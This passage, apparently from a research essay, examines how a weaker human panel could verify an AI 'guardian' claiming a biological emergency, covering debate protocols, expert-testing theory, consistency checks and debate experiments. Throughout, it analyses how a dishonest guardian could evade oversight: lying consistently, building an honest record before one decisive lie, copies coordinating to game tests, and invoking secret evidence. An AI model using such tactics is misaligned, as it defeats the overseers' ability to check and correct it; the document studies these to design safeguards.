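The earliest answer was doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2023. It lets an honest debater always win without needing vastly more computing power than its opponent. The drawback, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is that debaters must write out the full argument in steps that humans could judge. If each claim rests on ten others and the argument goes six levels deep, that means a million steps. Humans need to judge only one of them, so the machines do most of the work, which a very fast guardian might be able to handle. The method doesn't work if the guardian's reasoning can't be broken into human-sized steps.

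Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, keeps the short format. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now assigns each a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward is proportional to his error. The debate then moves into that subclaim, and at the lowest level a human judgment replaces Bob's estimate.

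Suppose Alice offers a thousand subclaims, one of them false, and neither system can tell which. Bob can say that each is 99.9% likely to be true and also that one is false, so the whole claim fails. Whichever subclaim Alice picks, his figure is probably off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so she earns almost nothing and no longer benefits from being unable to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has one that beats false claims on average and needs only moderately more computing power than hers.

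This puts an honest Alice at a disadvantage, because Bob can also cast doubt on a true argument by giving low probabilities to many of its parts. She is sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims make little difference to the conclusion. When every available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, which makes sense for training an AI system, but rejecting a true argument that an emergency exists could allow a plague.

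Their guarantee has two other weaknesses. First, the computation Bob needs grows so steeply with the number of subclaims that the theorem is useful only for splitting a claim into a few parts at a time. With thirty parts, one factor in the bound is 2<sup>90</sup>, about 10<sup>27</sup>. Second, the guarantee against false claims holds only on average over some range of questions. Real emergencies are rare and strange, so a guardian could be reliable on average and still be wrong about most of these.

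The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became co-authors of the corrected version in July 2026.

### A protocol based on sensitivity

The same three and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have Bob choose subclaims at random, in a way that depends on how easily a few mistakes could overturn Alice's conclusion. A debate goes as follows:

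1. Alice answers the question. She breaks it into subclaims and says which are true and which are false. Under a rule that everyone agreed beforehand, such as "a majority is enough", these answers must imply her answer to the question, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive her argument is. If the figure is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more. Alice now has to defend her answer to that subclaim in the same way.
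4. After a fixed number of levels, a human judges the remaining subclaim directly. Alice wins if the human agrees with her.

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. To calculate it, Bob finds every set of answers that would overturn the conclusion if they were all wrong. He then gives each subclaim a weight so that each of these sets has a total weight of at least 1 and the total over all subclaims is as small as possible. That smallest total is ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers must form one of these sets, so when Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of finding a wrong answer.

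Bob only needs to know how Alice's answers fit together, not which of them are wrong. This avoids the obfuscated arguments problem because an argument with one false step hidden among a thousand necessary ones has a sensitivity of 1,000, and Alice loses for making it.

Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy for both systems, meaning each does best by being honest whatever the other does. If Alice is right and has an argument within the sensitivity limit, she always wins. If she is wrong, Bob can follow the same simple procedure against any trick she tries, whereas in prover-estimator debate his winning strategy depends on hers, possibly in complicated ways. The new guarantee also covers each claim instead of an average over many, so it applies to a one-off emergency as much as to a routine question.

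### Checking the pathogen claim

Suppose a charter lists 30 indicators of a planned biological attack and says that the guardian may act if a majority of them, at least 16, hold. The guardian names 20 that it says hold. If it is false that a majority hold, at most 15 do, so at least 5 of the 20 claims are false. A reviewer who investigates one of the 20 at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false one, and the sensitivity is 4. If the reviewer investigates 11 different ones at random, the chance of missing every false one is less than 1%.

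Suppose the guardian's case depends on 20 claims all being true, such as that the group has the sequence, that it has a machine that can make the DNA, and that the machine works. If only one is false, a reviewer who checks one claim at random has a 1 in 20 chance of finding it, and a reviewer who checks 19 at random still has a 5% chance of missing it.

| What the guardian claims | Fewest false items if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds one | Sensitivity | Different checks needed for under a 1% chance of missing |
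|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 30 hold, majority suffices | 1 | 1/16 | 16 | 16 |
| 18 of 30 hold, majority suffices | 3 | 1/6 | 6 | 14 |
| 20 of 30 hold, majority suffices | 5 | 1/4 | 4 | 11 |
| 25 of 30 hold, majority suffices | 10 | 2/5 | 2.5 | 8 |
| All 30 hold, majority suffices | 15 | 1/2 | 2 | 6 |
| All 20 links of a chain hold | 1 | 1/20 | 20 | 20 |

The more indicators a dishonest guardian claims, the more false ones it has to include, and the fewer checks reviewers need to catch it. Its safest lie is to claim that a bare majority of the indicators are present, but reviewers can refuse to consider a claim that narrow.

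Chains are a more serious difficulty, because the case for an emergency often depends on several claims that must all be true. For example, a group is about to attack with a deadly virus only if it both has the virus and wants to use it. A guardian could make its case easier to check by using a few links and supporting each with a lot of evidence. If there were five necessary links, each resting on 20 out of 30 indicators, the panel could make 11 checks on every link, or 55 in all. If any link were false, the panel would have a better than 99% chance of finding out.

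The number of runs needed rises quickly when humans can't judge the indicators directly. Suppose that each indicator rests on 30 smaller facts, and each of those on 30 more, with 20 claimed and a majority required at every level. That makes 27,000 facts at the bottom level. Each run of the protocol follows one path down and ends with one human judgment. When a claim is false, the chance that the run picks another false claim at the next level down is 1/4, so a single run exposes a false alarm with a probability of only 1/64. The panel would need 293 independent runs to have a 99% chance of catching it, compared with 72 if there were two levels.

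This is far fewer than 27,000 judgments, but Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do very much better. To reach the right answer with constant probability over d levels, a checker must ask humans a number of questions that grows in proportion to ρ<sup>d</sup>, even if it can see the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help. If it asks fewer, false answers can always be hidden in places it seldom checks. In the three-level example, a checker that errs at most 1% of the time in either direction must ask at least 63 questions.

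The lower bound treats human judgment as a black box, so the only way to learn what a human would say is to ask. Some classical interactive proofs avoid such limits by using the mathematical structure of the computation they check. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgment, because it would mean more or less reading the code that produces the judgment.

### When the human checker makes mistakes

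In all these protocols, the human's answer at the bottom is correct by definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) drop this assumption in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. A person questions a single AI system about a fixed claim and checks what it provides. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed. The AI system may give an inadequate answer even when the claim is true, and the person may carry out a check wrongly.

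Let q be the chance that a false claim passes a check that the person does correctly, and c the chance that the person does it correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check done incorrectly, so it passes each check with a probability of at most 1 − c(1 − q), and all n checks with a probability of at most (1 − c(1 − q))<sup>n</sup>. If a is the chance that an honest system answers adequately, a true claim passes all n checks with a probability of at least (ac)<sup>n</sup>. Both bounds shrink as n grows, because each extra check is another obstacle for a false claim and another chance for somebody to make a mistake about a true one.

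Investigators' errors have a large effect in the example with 20 indicators. Suppose that the guardian answers every question adequately and that the investigators judge each indicator correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. The panel then needs 12 different checks instead of 11 to keep the chance of accepting a false alarm below 1%, and a true alarm passes all 12 only 54% of the time. With 99% accuracy, 11 checks are enough, and a true alarm passes them all 90% of the time. In the three-level case, a true alarm would pass all 293 runs only about 5% of the time, even with 99% accuracy.

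If three people judge each fact independently and the majority prevails, the figure for the 293 runs rises from 5% to about 92%, though this takes 879 judgments. But people who look at the same confusing document may well misread it in the same way. Zhang and colleagues require their bound on human error to hold even against a system whose answers are accurate but laid out to make checking difficult. A success rate averaged over ordinary tasks would not show that the bound holds against such a system, and a guardian would be unusually good at confusing people.

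Zhang and colleagues use the example of an organiser who checks that a conference schedule has no clashes. The schedule must meet all 100 requirements, which makes this a chain. If the organiser picks requirements at random and checks each one correctly 90% of the time, more than 300 checks must pass to keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule to at most 5%, but the organiser in the example has time for only 20.

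Several short checks can also be more reliable than one long one. In another example, a person has to check the product of two large grids of numbers. Multiplying the grids again by hand would catch any error if done correctly, but the person manages this only 93.8% of the time, which leaves up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong answer. A short randomised test exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Running it five times brings the chance of accepting a wrong answer below 3.3% and still accepts a correct one at least 91% of the time. The human error rates are assumptions. Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only with AI systems in both roles, so nobody yet knows how reliably people would carry out such checks.

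One of their suggestions would suit an emergency panel. The organiser writes the list of requirements before talking to the AI system, so its answers can't influence the list. The organiser may also follow up on anything that looks suspicious, as long as each round has a fixed chance of being a random check from the list. The guarantee then depends only on the random checks, and anything found by following hunches is extra. If a panel of perfect investigators gave half its effort to hunches, each check of the 20 indicators would have a guaranteed 1 in 8 chance of exposing a false alarm instead of 1 in 4.

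### Whether AI systems can learn to debate honestly

The theorems describe how well-played debates end, but developers would have to train systems to play them well. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study this training as learning over many rounds. In each round, the systems receive a question, one of them proposes an answer, they debate it, and the judge gives a verdict. The systems never see the true answer and must work out from the verdicts alone how the judge's decisions relate to the truth.

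Debaters can make more mistakes when they compete than when they cooperate. Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which two rival debaters, each using the strategy that does best against the worst possible opponent, may be wrong in half of all rounds, however long they continue. Two systems that cooperate to get as much as they can from the judge make at most one mistake. This shows that a good debating game may be a poor way to teach, but the case is artificial and doesn't show that rivalry usually fails.

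A single misjudged debate can also cause many mistakes. Let d be the number of mistakes that the best possible learner might make with a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues find cases in which k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to kd. They also prove that a suitable cooperative method makes at most 16kd mistakes on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers apart from a few corrupted ones, the share of mistakes eventually falls to about the share of corrupted answers, but in debate it may never fall to about the share of wrong verdicts.

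During an emergency, a panel could run a debate between existing systems without training anything. But if developers trained the rival system by having people judge its debates, those judges' errors may have made it less reliable than its general ability suggests.

### How well emergency claims fit the assumptions

Zhang and colleagues restrict their guarantees to claims that are either true or false, such as "This freezer contains live virus." The claim "This threat is grave enough to justify searching homes" also involves a judgment about what is worth doing, so people who agree on every fact may disagree about it. A charter can get around this by defining an emergency as 16 out of 30 indicators holding, which is either true or false.

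The verdict now depends on whether the list of indicators is sound. Li and colleagues require that humans can easily verify that the right answers to the subclaims settle the original question. A vaccine laboratory might innocently meet 20 of the indicators, because it also orders DNA, buys specialised equipment and stores live virus. Every random check would pass, and the alarm would still be false. The proofs protect reviewers against false indicators, but not against true ones that support the wrong conclusion. Schmitt's objection also applies here, since he thought that nobody could describe a true emergency in advance. If a new kind of threat appears and the guardian has to write the list itself, the panel must judge whether the list is sound, and that may take the expertise it lacks.

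Someone also has to be able to answer the simple questions that a debate comes down to. Irving and colleagues remark that it is useless to debate whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Debating a fact that exists only in the guardian's own records raises the same problem, and which facts outsiders can observe for themselves varies greatly from one threat to another. Irving and colleagues also worry that judges, like people generally, tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and that a debate about advanced biology may end in a statement whose words the judge doesn't understand. They want judges to reward a debater who successfully argues that a question is too hard to settle. In an emergency, the panel would still have to decide what to do after hearing that the question was too hard.

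The rival has less to do in later protocols. In the original theorem, Bob must be able to find any flaw, however well hidden. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, he calculates weights and picks at random. For the 30 indicators, the panel could do this itself with a pocket calculator and dice, which would remove the risk that Bob colludes with the guardian and steers the debate towards true subclaims. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 paper by Liyan Chen, Yael Kalai and Zoe Xi, removes the need for a rival for some computations, including those that still give the right result when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. A capable and independent rival would still be valuable for arguing that the list is misleading or that the facts have an innocent explanation.

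The honest guardian must be able to present its case in a form that is not too sensitive to small errors. If the only evidence of a plot is a long chain of inferences, the panel will reject a true alarm even though nobody has done anything wrong.

Time is the hardest constraint to plan for because the guardian tells the panel how much is left. Teams can do separate checks at the same time, so 11 site visits might take a day. The 293 runs of the deeper argument would need many more people, and each run has to go through its levels in order. A guardian that claims an attack is only hours away could leave the panel time for 5 checks instead of 11, and a false alarm about the 20 indicators could then go undetected 19% of the time.

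A few checks may still be enough to change the decision. In the earlier calculation, an alarm from the less reliable guardian had an 8.8% chance of being genuine. That was just short of the 9.1% needed for consent when the loss averted was ten times the harm of a false alarm. If a true alarm always passes a random check and a false one passes at most three times in four, a single passed check raises the chance to about 11%, so the panel should consent.

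## Theories of judging an expert one cannot match

A panel that cannot judge the guardian's evidence, or has time for only a few checks, can still consider whether the guardian is a credible source. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) distinguishes two ways for a layperson to decide between experts who disagree. The layperson can try to settle the issue directly, which is extremely unpromising because the experts know so much more, or can assess how reliable the experts are.

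### The novice and the two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably trust one of two rival experts over the other without becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), signs of bias, and track records.

Arguments are of limited help to a novice, who cannot tell whether many of an expert's premises are true. Goldman calls such premises esoteric. But a novice can notice that one expert answers every point while her opponent answers none, and Goldman takes this as some evidence of superior expertise. He trusts quick and smooth delivery much less, since a coached witness can have that too. Even answering every point is weak evidence when the expert is a superintelligence, because the guardian could probably produce an answer to every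 objection whether or not the pathogen existed, and the panel could not tell a real rebuttal from an empty one.

Goldman argues that agreement among experts counts as evidence only if they reach their views at least partly independently. Suppose a second AI system backs 80% of the guardian's true alarms and 80% of its false ones. By Goldman's argument, which uses Bayes' rule, the second system's support should not make the panel more confident in an alarm, even though the system sometimes disagrees with the guardian. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The panel would still want to know how the second system reached its view.

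Appraisals of the guardian would have to come from its developers or from other AI systems. They could confirm that the guardian is highly capable, but the panel already knows that and is more worried about its honesty. Bias is easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A guardian also has an obvious interest in being believed if it gains powers whenever the panel believes it. But Goldman advises preferring the less biased of two experts, and a panel with one guardian may have no other expert to consult.

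Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to tell. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can infer that she is an expert without becoming one. Novices can also judge a treatment by whether patients who receive it recover faster than those who don't. Emergencies offer no such comparison, because nobody sees what suspected plotters would have done if the guardian had left them alone.

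### How an ignorant forecaster can pass a test

A forecaster who knows how the test works can fake some kinds of good record. One common test is calibration, which requires that events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who correctly says 100% for every rainy day and 0% for every dry day is perfectly calibrated, but so is one who says 50% every day.

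Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather turns out to be. The forecaster has to randomise, because otherwise the weather could always be the opposite of what the forecast suggests.

The trick is easier to see in a weaker test that only compares the average forecast with how often the event happens. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes a forecaster who says 100% when past forecasts have been too low on average, 0% when they have been too high, and 50% when they have been exactly right. The sum of the forecasts never differs from the number of events by more than one half, so after 100 forecasts the average is within half a percentage point of the true frequency.

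Better tests of the same general kind have the same weakness. Sandroni (2003), in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts*, extended the result from calibration to any test over a fixed period that rarely fails true forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni then proved a more general version under three conditions:

- The test is unlikely to reject an expert who reports the true probabilities, whatever those are.
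- It uses only the events so far and the forecasts the expert actually made along the way.
- The expert knows the test, or knows the odds with which the tester will choose each possible test.

Under these conditions, if a true expert always has at least a 95% chance of passing, an ignorant one can get as close to a 95% chance as he likes, whatever happens. The proof treats forecasting as a game against Nature. A forecaster who knew Nature's probabilities could report them and pass 95% of the time. A minimax theorem from game theory then implies that some randomized strategy does almost as well without knowing them. Heavier penalties for failure do not help, because if a contract based on such a test would attract every informed expert, it would also attract an ignorant one. More data does not help either, and Shmaya (2008) proved a related result for testers with infinitely long records.

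Dropping one of the conditions can make a working test possible again. If the expert must hand over a complete theory at the start, including its predictions for circumstances that may never arise, the tester can use those extra predictions. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) presents a test that an ignorant expert cannot reliably pass and a true expert is unlikely to fail. A charter could therefore require the guardian to deposit its whole model of biological risk in advance, though the model would have to make definite predictions in every situation.

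Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, gives the tester her own beliefs about which processes are likely. Under general conditions on those beliefs, she can usually tell informed experts from uninformed ones. The test may reject an informed expert when she needs the expert least, because she would soon have learned the true probabilities herself.

Other remedies suit human experts better than a guardian. Some theorists limit how much computation the expert can do, but a superintelligence would have plenty. The tester could also keep the test secret, since Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy lets an ignorant expert pass every test of this kind, but a guardian that knew its reviewers well might guess which test they would choose.

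These results show that passing a test may be poor evidence of knowledge, so the panel should consider which test the guardian passed. They don't show that a guardian with a good record is likely to be ignorant, and a superintelligence would presumably know a great deal about biology.

### What a rival forecaster adds

Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the rain example, the perfect forecaster scores 0 and the one who always says 50% scores 0.25. But a tester who doesn't know how predictable the weather is cannot say what score is good enough. If rain depended on a fair coin toss, 0.25 would be the best score anyone could expect.

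A tester who compares two experts doesn't need to set a pass mark. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) considers two experts, one of whom knows the true probabilities. The tester multiplies the probabilities that each expert gave to what happened, and trusts the expert with the larger product. The ignorant expert can no longer rely on a strategy that works whatever happens, because the tester also has the informed expert's forecasts. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that the test reaches any desired precision within a fixed time and doesn't use predictions about circumstances that never arose. The ignorant expert can survive the test only by making forecasts close to the informed expert's, in which case trusting the wrong expert does less harm.

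The comparison shows which forecaster is better but not whether either is right. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) gives an example in which a fair coin decides whether it rains, while one forecaster always puts the chance of rain at 60% and the other always puts it at 10%. If it rains on 10 days out of 20, the test favours the first by about 18,000 to 1, though both are wrong. A panel could therefore be very confident that the guardian is better than its rival and still not know how often the guardian raises false alarms.

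*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) describes a "cross-calibration" test that two forecasters can both fail. Suppose that on many occasions the guardian puts the chance of an attack at 40% and its rival puts it at 10%. The frequency of attacks on those occasions cannot match both figures, so at least one forecaster must fail. In the long run, a true expert always passes, whatever the others do. If a true expert is present, a false one fails in all but a set of possible worlds that is small in a topological sense, though not necessarily improbable.

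A stricter version of the test prevents two false experts from both passing when no true expert is present, except in a similarly small set of cases. It may also fail some true experts, and it works only if the false experts cannot coordinate their random choices. Otherwise, as Feinberg and Stewart note, they could act as one and manipulate the test. Two copies of the same guardian could probably coordinate this way without exchanging a message.

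### Why emergencies make records less useful

Both comparisons require forecasts on which the rivals disagree and whose outcomes become known, and serious plots provide very few of these. If real plots arise in one month out of a thousand, a forecaster who always gives a 0.1% chance of a plot has an expected Brier score of about 0.001. That is nearly as good as a perfect forecaster's score of 0, even though this forecaster never gives a useful warning.

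The panel could look only at the alarms. Suppose the guardian has raised ten, and all ten proved genuine. If each alarm had the same independent chance of being false, and that chance was 26%, a run of ten genuine alarms would still happen about 5% of the time. So the record rules out a share of false alarms above 26% with 95% confidence, but not a smaller one. (This is the share of alarms that are false, not the false-alarm rate.)

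Even 26% assumes that reviewers would have discovered every false alarm. The table shows how the upper limit changes if they would discover only some of them:

| Alarms with no known error | Reviewers discover every false alarm | They discover half | They discover one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% | No limit below 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% | 48% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

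At one alarm a year, it would take three centuries to reach the last row. If reviewers discover only one false alarm in five, a record of ten false alarms would still look clean about 11% of the time. Reviewers can also mistake a real alarm for a false one when the guardian stops the plot in time.

### Whether skill at ordinary forecasts carries over

A guardian could build a much longer record on ordinary questions. Researchers already score AI forecasters on elections, prices and conflicts, using questions that often resolve within weeks or months. Thousands of accurate forecasts would be good evidence that the guardian understands the world, and would make an honest mistake about the pathogen somewhat less likely. How much less likely depends on whether the record includes anything that resembles a rare biological plot.

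The panel can learn little about deceit from the record. A guardian that planned to lie once, when the lie would win it wide powers, would have every reason to forecast elections honestly until then. If an honest guardian and a patient liar would produce the same 10,000 forecasts, those forecasts cannot help the panel tell them apart.

Forecasts about the emergency itself would be more useful. Before inspectors visit the laboratory, the panel could ask the guardian to predict three unusual things they will find there. Anyone can check those predictions afterwards, as with Goldman's eclipse. Suppose the guardian would get all three right if the alarm were true, but would get each right by luck only one time in five if it were false. Three correct predictions would then be 125 times as likely with a true alarm as with a false one, which would raise the less reliable guardian's chance of being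 right from 8.8% to about 92%. The method only works for threats that leave something to inspect.

### Catching contradictions

The panel can sometimes show that the guardian is wrong without knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied this idea to chess, forecasting and legal decisions. A strong chess program gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and the language model GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get worse at some point, which is impossible. An AI judge granted some defendants bail only after the researchers added a crime to their records. A person could recognize each of these errors without being a better chess player, forecaster or judge.

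*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) later measured how inconsistent a system's forecasts are by how much money a trader could make from the contradictions. If a system gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a trader can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that candidate wins. She collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so she makes at least 20 cents. Systems with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores, which measure accuracy, so checking consistency can give some indication of accuracy before the outcomes are known.

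In the pathogen case, the panel could put related questions to separate copies of the guardian that cannot communicate, then check whether their answers are consistent. The chance of an attack within a month cannot be lower than the chance within a week, and the chance that the group has the virus and will use it cannot exceed the chance that it has the virus. A contradiction would be a good reason to delay consent if there is time, though it might come from a small error in a claim that is otherwise true.

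A guardian that lies consistently would pass all these checks. It could answer every question as if the plot existed, and its probabilities would obey all the rules, because the rules only require its beliefs to fit together. Separate copies could even work out the same story independently. The correlation between consistency and accuracy does not help much here, since it comes from systems that made mistakes without trying to deceive anyone. Consistency checks do make lying harder when some answers concern facts that outsiders can observe, because a more detailed story gives inspectors more chances to find a false claim.

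### Making silence suspicious

In economics, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that a sufficiently sceptical listener can make an informed party reveal everything if that party can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

Suppose the panel knows that independent laboratories ran ten tests on a sample of the alleged pathogen and sent signed results only to the guardian. Each result either supports the claim that the organism is dangerous or counts against it. The panel announces that it will treat any missing result as unfavourable. The guardian will then show every favourable result, because withholding one would make its case look weaker. If it shows eight favourable results, the panel can infer that the other two were unfavourable.

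The panel doesn't need to trust the guardian for this to work, but it must know which evidence the guardian has and which decision the guardian wants. The evidence must be impossible to forge and easy to disclose, and the panel must be able to tell what each item means. Signed test results may meet these conditions, but the guardian's own transcripts do not, and neither does a long argument about proteins that no human can follow.

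Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, show that rival informants can make up for a listener who isn't sceptical enough. If the panel is about to make the wrong decision, one party who has the missing evidence and prefers the right decision is enough, because that party will disclose the evidence. A rival AI system with no access to the guardian's file has no such evidence to disclose. The accused might, since an innocent laboratory would be glad to open its freezers, but the panel could not ask without warning a guilty one. An innocent person may also have no evidence that there is no plot.

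Scepticism works less well when silence could have an innocent reason. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that an informed party can keep bad news hidden if listeners think it may have no news. Secrecy creates a similar problem for the panel, because publishing the evidence might expose an informant or teach others how to make the virus.

In the earlier figures, an alarm from the guardian with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 49% chance of being genuine before the panel sees any evidence. If the guardian could show evidence for every genuine alarm, an alarm without evidence would be false and the panel should refuse. But if 30% of genuine alarms rested on evidence too dangerous to disclose, an alarm raised without showing evidence would still have about a 22% chance of being genuine. That is well above the 9.1% needed for consent when the loss averted is ten times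 the harm of a false alarm. At that ratio, the panel should consent without seeing evidence once about one in ten genuine alarms has to rest on secret evidence. A dishonest guardian could then raise a false alarm, claim that its evidence must stay secret and expect the panel to agree. Letting a few trusted inspectors see the evidence in private would leave fewer innocent reasons for withholding it.

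### Choosing which fact to check

Sometimes the panel can verify only one fact before it must decide. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a speaker who knows two facts and a listener who can check only one of them. The speaker wants a yes whether or not it is justified. Glazer and Rubinstein show how to calculate the rule that leads the listener to make the fewest mistakes. Even a biased speaker's advice about which fact to check can be useful.

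If the virus being in either of two buildings would be an emergency, the panel should ask the guardian which building to search. A truthful guardian will name a building that holds the virus, but if the alarm is false, the panel won't find the virus in either one. If the panel chose a building without asking, it might search the empty one even though the emergency was real.

The advice still helps when the facts are a matter of degree. Suppose that the group's ability and its intent each have a score between 0 and 1, that all combinations are equally likely, and that there is an emergency if the scores add up to at least 1. A panel that always checks ability, and consents if the score is at least 1/2, will be wrong a quarter of the time. If the panel lets the guardian choose which score to check, the guardian will pick the higher one, so the panel has to raise its threshold. With a threshold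 of 2/3, it will be wrong only a sixth of the time.

When both facts must hold, the guardian's advice on which to check is worthless, because it will direct the panel to whichever one is true. The panel should choose for itself and check the fact that is most often missing in false alarms. Many innocent laboratories hold dangerous viruses, so intent may be the better fact to check if the panel can get evidence of it. But a guardian that can choose what kind of false alarm to raise will learn to fake the fact the panel checks. The panel then has to choose at random, and on average it will accept half of the claims in which only one fact is true.

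## Experiments with weaker judges of debates

A panel less capable than the guardian could ask a second AI system to argue against the guardian. According to the proofs, even a very weak judge can benefit from this if both systems argue well. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether judges benefit in practice, using human and AI judges that know less than the debaters or reason less well.

### How the experiments work

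In a typical experiment, a judge chooses between two answers to a question, and the researchers know which is right. The judge works alone, questions one adviser (consultancy) or follows a debate between two advisers. In a debate, the researchers usually assign each debater a different answer. In consultancy, they assign the adviser an answer at random, so the adviser argues for the wrong one half the time. They then compare how often judges choose correctly in each setup.

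Guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy, and so does believing every consultant, since half of them are wrong. A judge who knows nothing about the question can beat 50% in consultancy only by telling honest consultants from dishonest ones.

Researchers have put judges at a disadvantage in two ways, which match the guardian's advantages in information and reasoning. Some experiments hide a text from the judge that the debaters can read. Others show the judge everything but use a judge that reasons less well than the debaters. Debate has helped more reliably in the experiments with a hidden text.

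### Judges who cannot see the evidence

The earliest results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 people 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words and asked them a hard question about it. In some rounds people also saw quotations from the story, and in others they saw quotations and an argument for each answer. The quotations helped, but adding the arguments did not help further. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found that adding counter-arguments made no difference either.

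Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story completely from the judges and used people as debaters, most of them from a university debating team. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. About half of the mistakes in consultancy happened because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

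AI debaters soon improved. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges were 88% accurate with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. As in the earlier experiment, judges could see which quotations came from the story, so they had verifiable evidence. Each debater also had a reason to present whatever evidence the other left out, much like the rival informants Milgrom and Roberts described.

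*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic, with AI systems as judges. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, it did little or no better with a debate than by answering alone. When the debaters had a text that was hidden from the judge, the judge did worse with a debate about the text than when it could read the text itself.

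In the pathogen case, a rival system might therefore help most by finding something the guardian left out, such as a message in which the supposed plotters cancel an order. These experiments give less reason to think a rival could help when everyone has the virus's genetic sequence and only the machines can tell whether it would spread through the air. They also suggest that the panel should start by reading the guardian's file itself, if it can understand it.

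### When the judge sees everything

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge who has all the information. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A strong AI system proposed an answer and defended it. A second copy of the system, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. Nobody told the critic which side to take, so it resembled an AI system that reviews an emergency claim and is free to endorse it.

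They scored judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for always giving the same verdict. The F1 score for "correct" verdicts combines the share of those verdicts that were right with the share of correct answers that the judge recognised. Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 score for "incorrect" verdicts. If three answers in four are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 43%, because its F1 score for "incorrect" verdicts is zero.

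The table shows the five pairings. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through its own check.

| Task | Debaters (share they solve alone) | Judge (share it solves alone) | Gain in macro-F1 from debate over consultancy | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
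| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 points (could be chance) | 82%, 31% |
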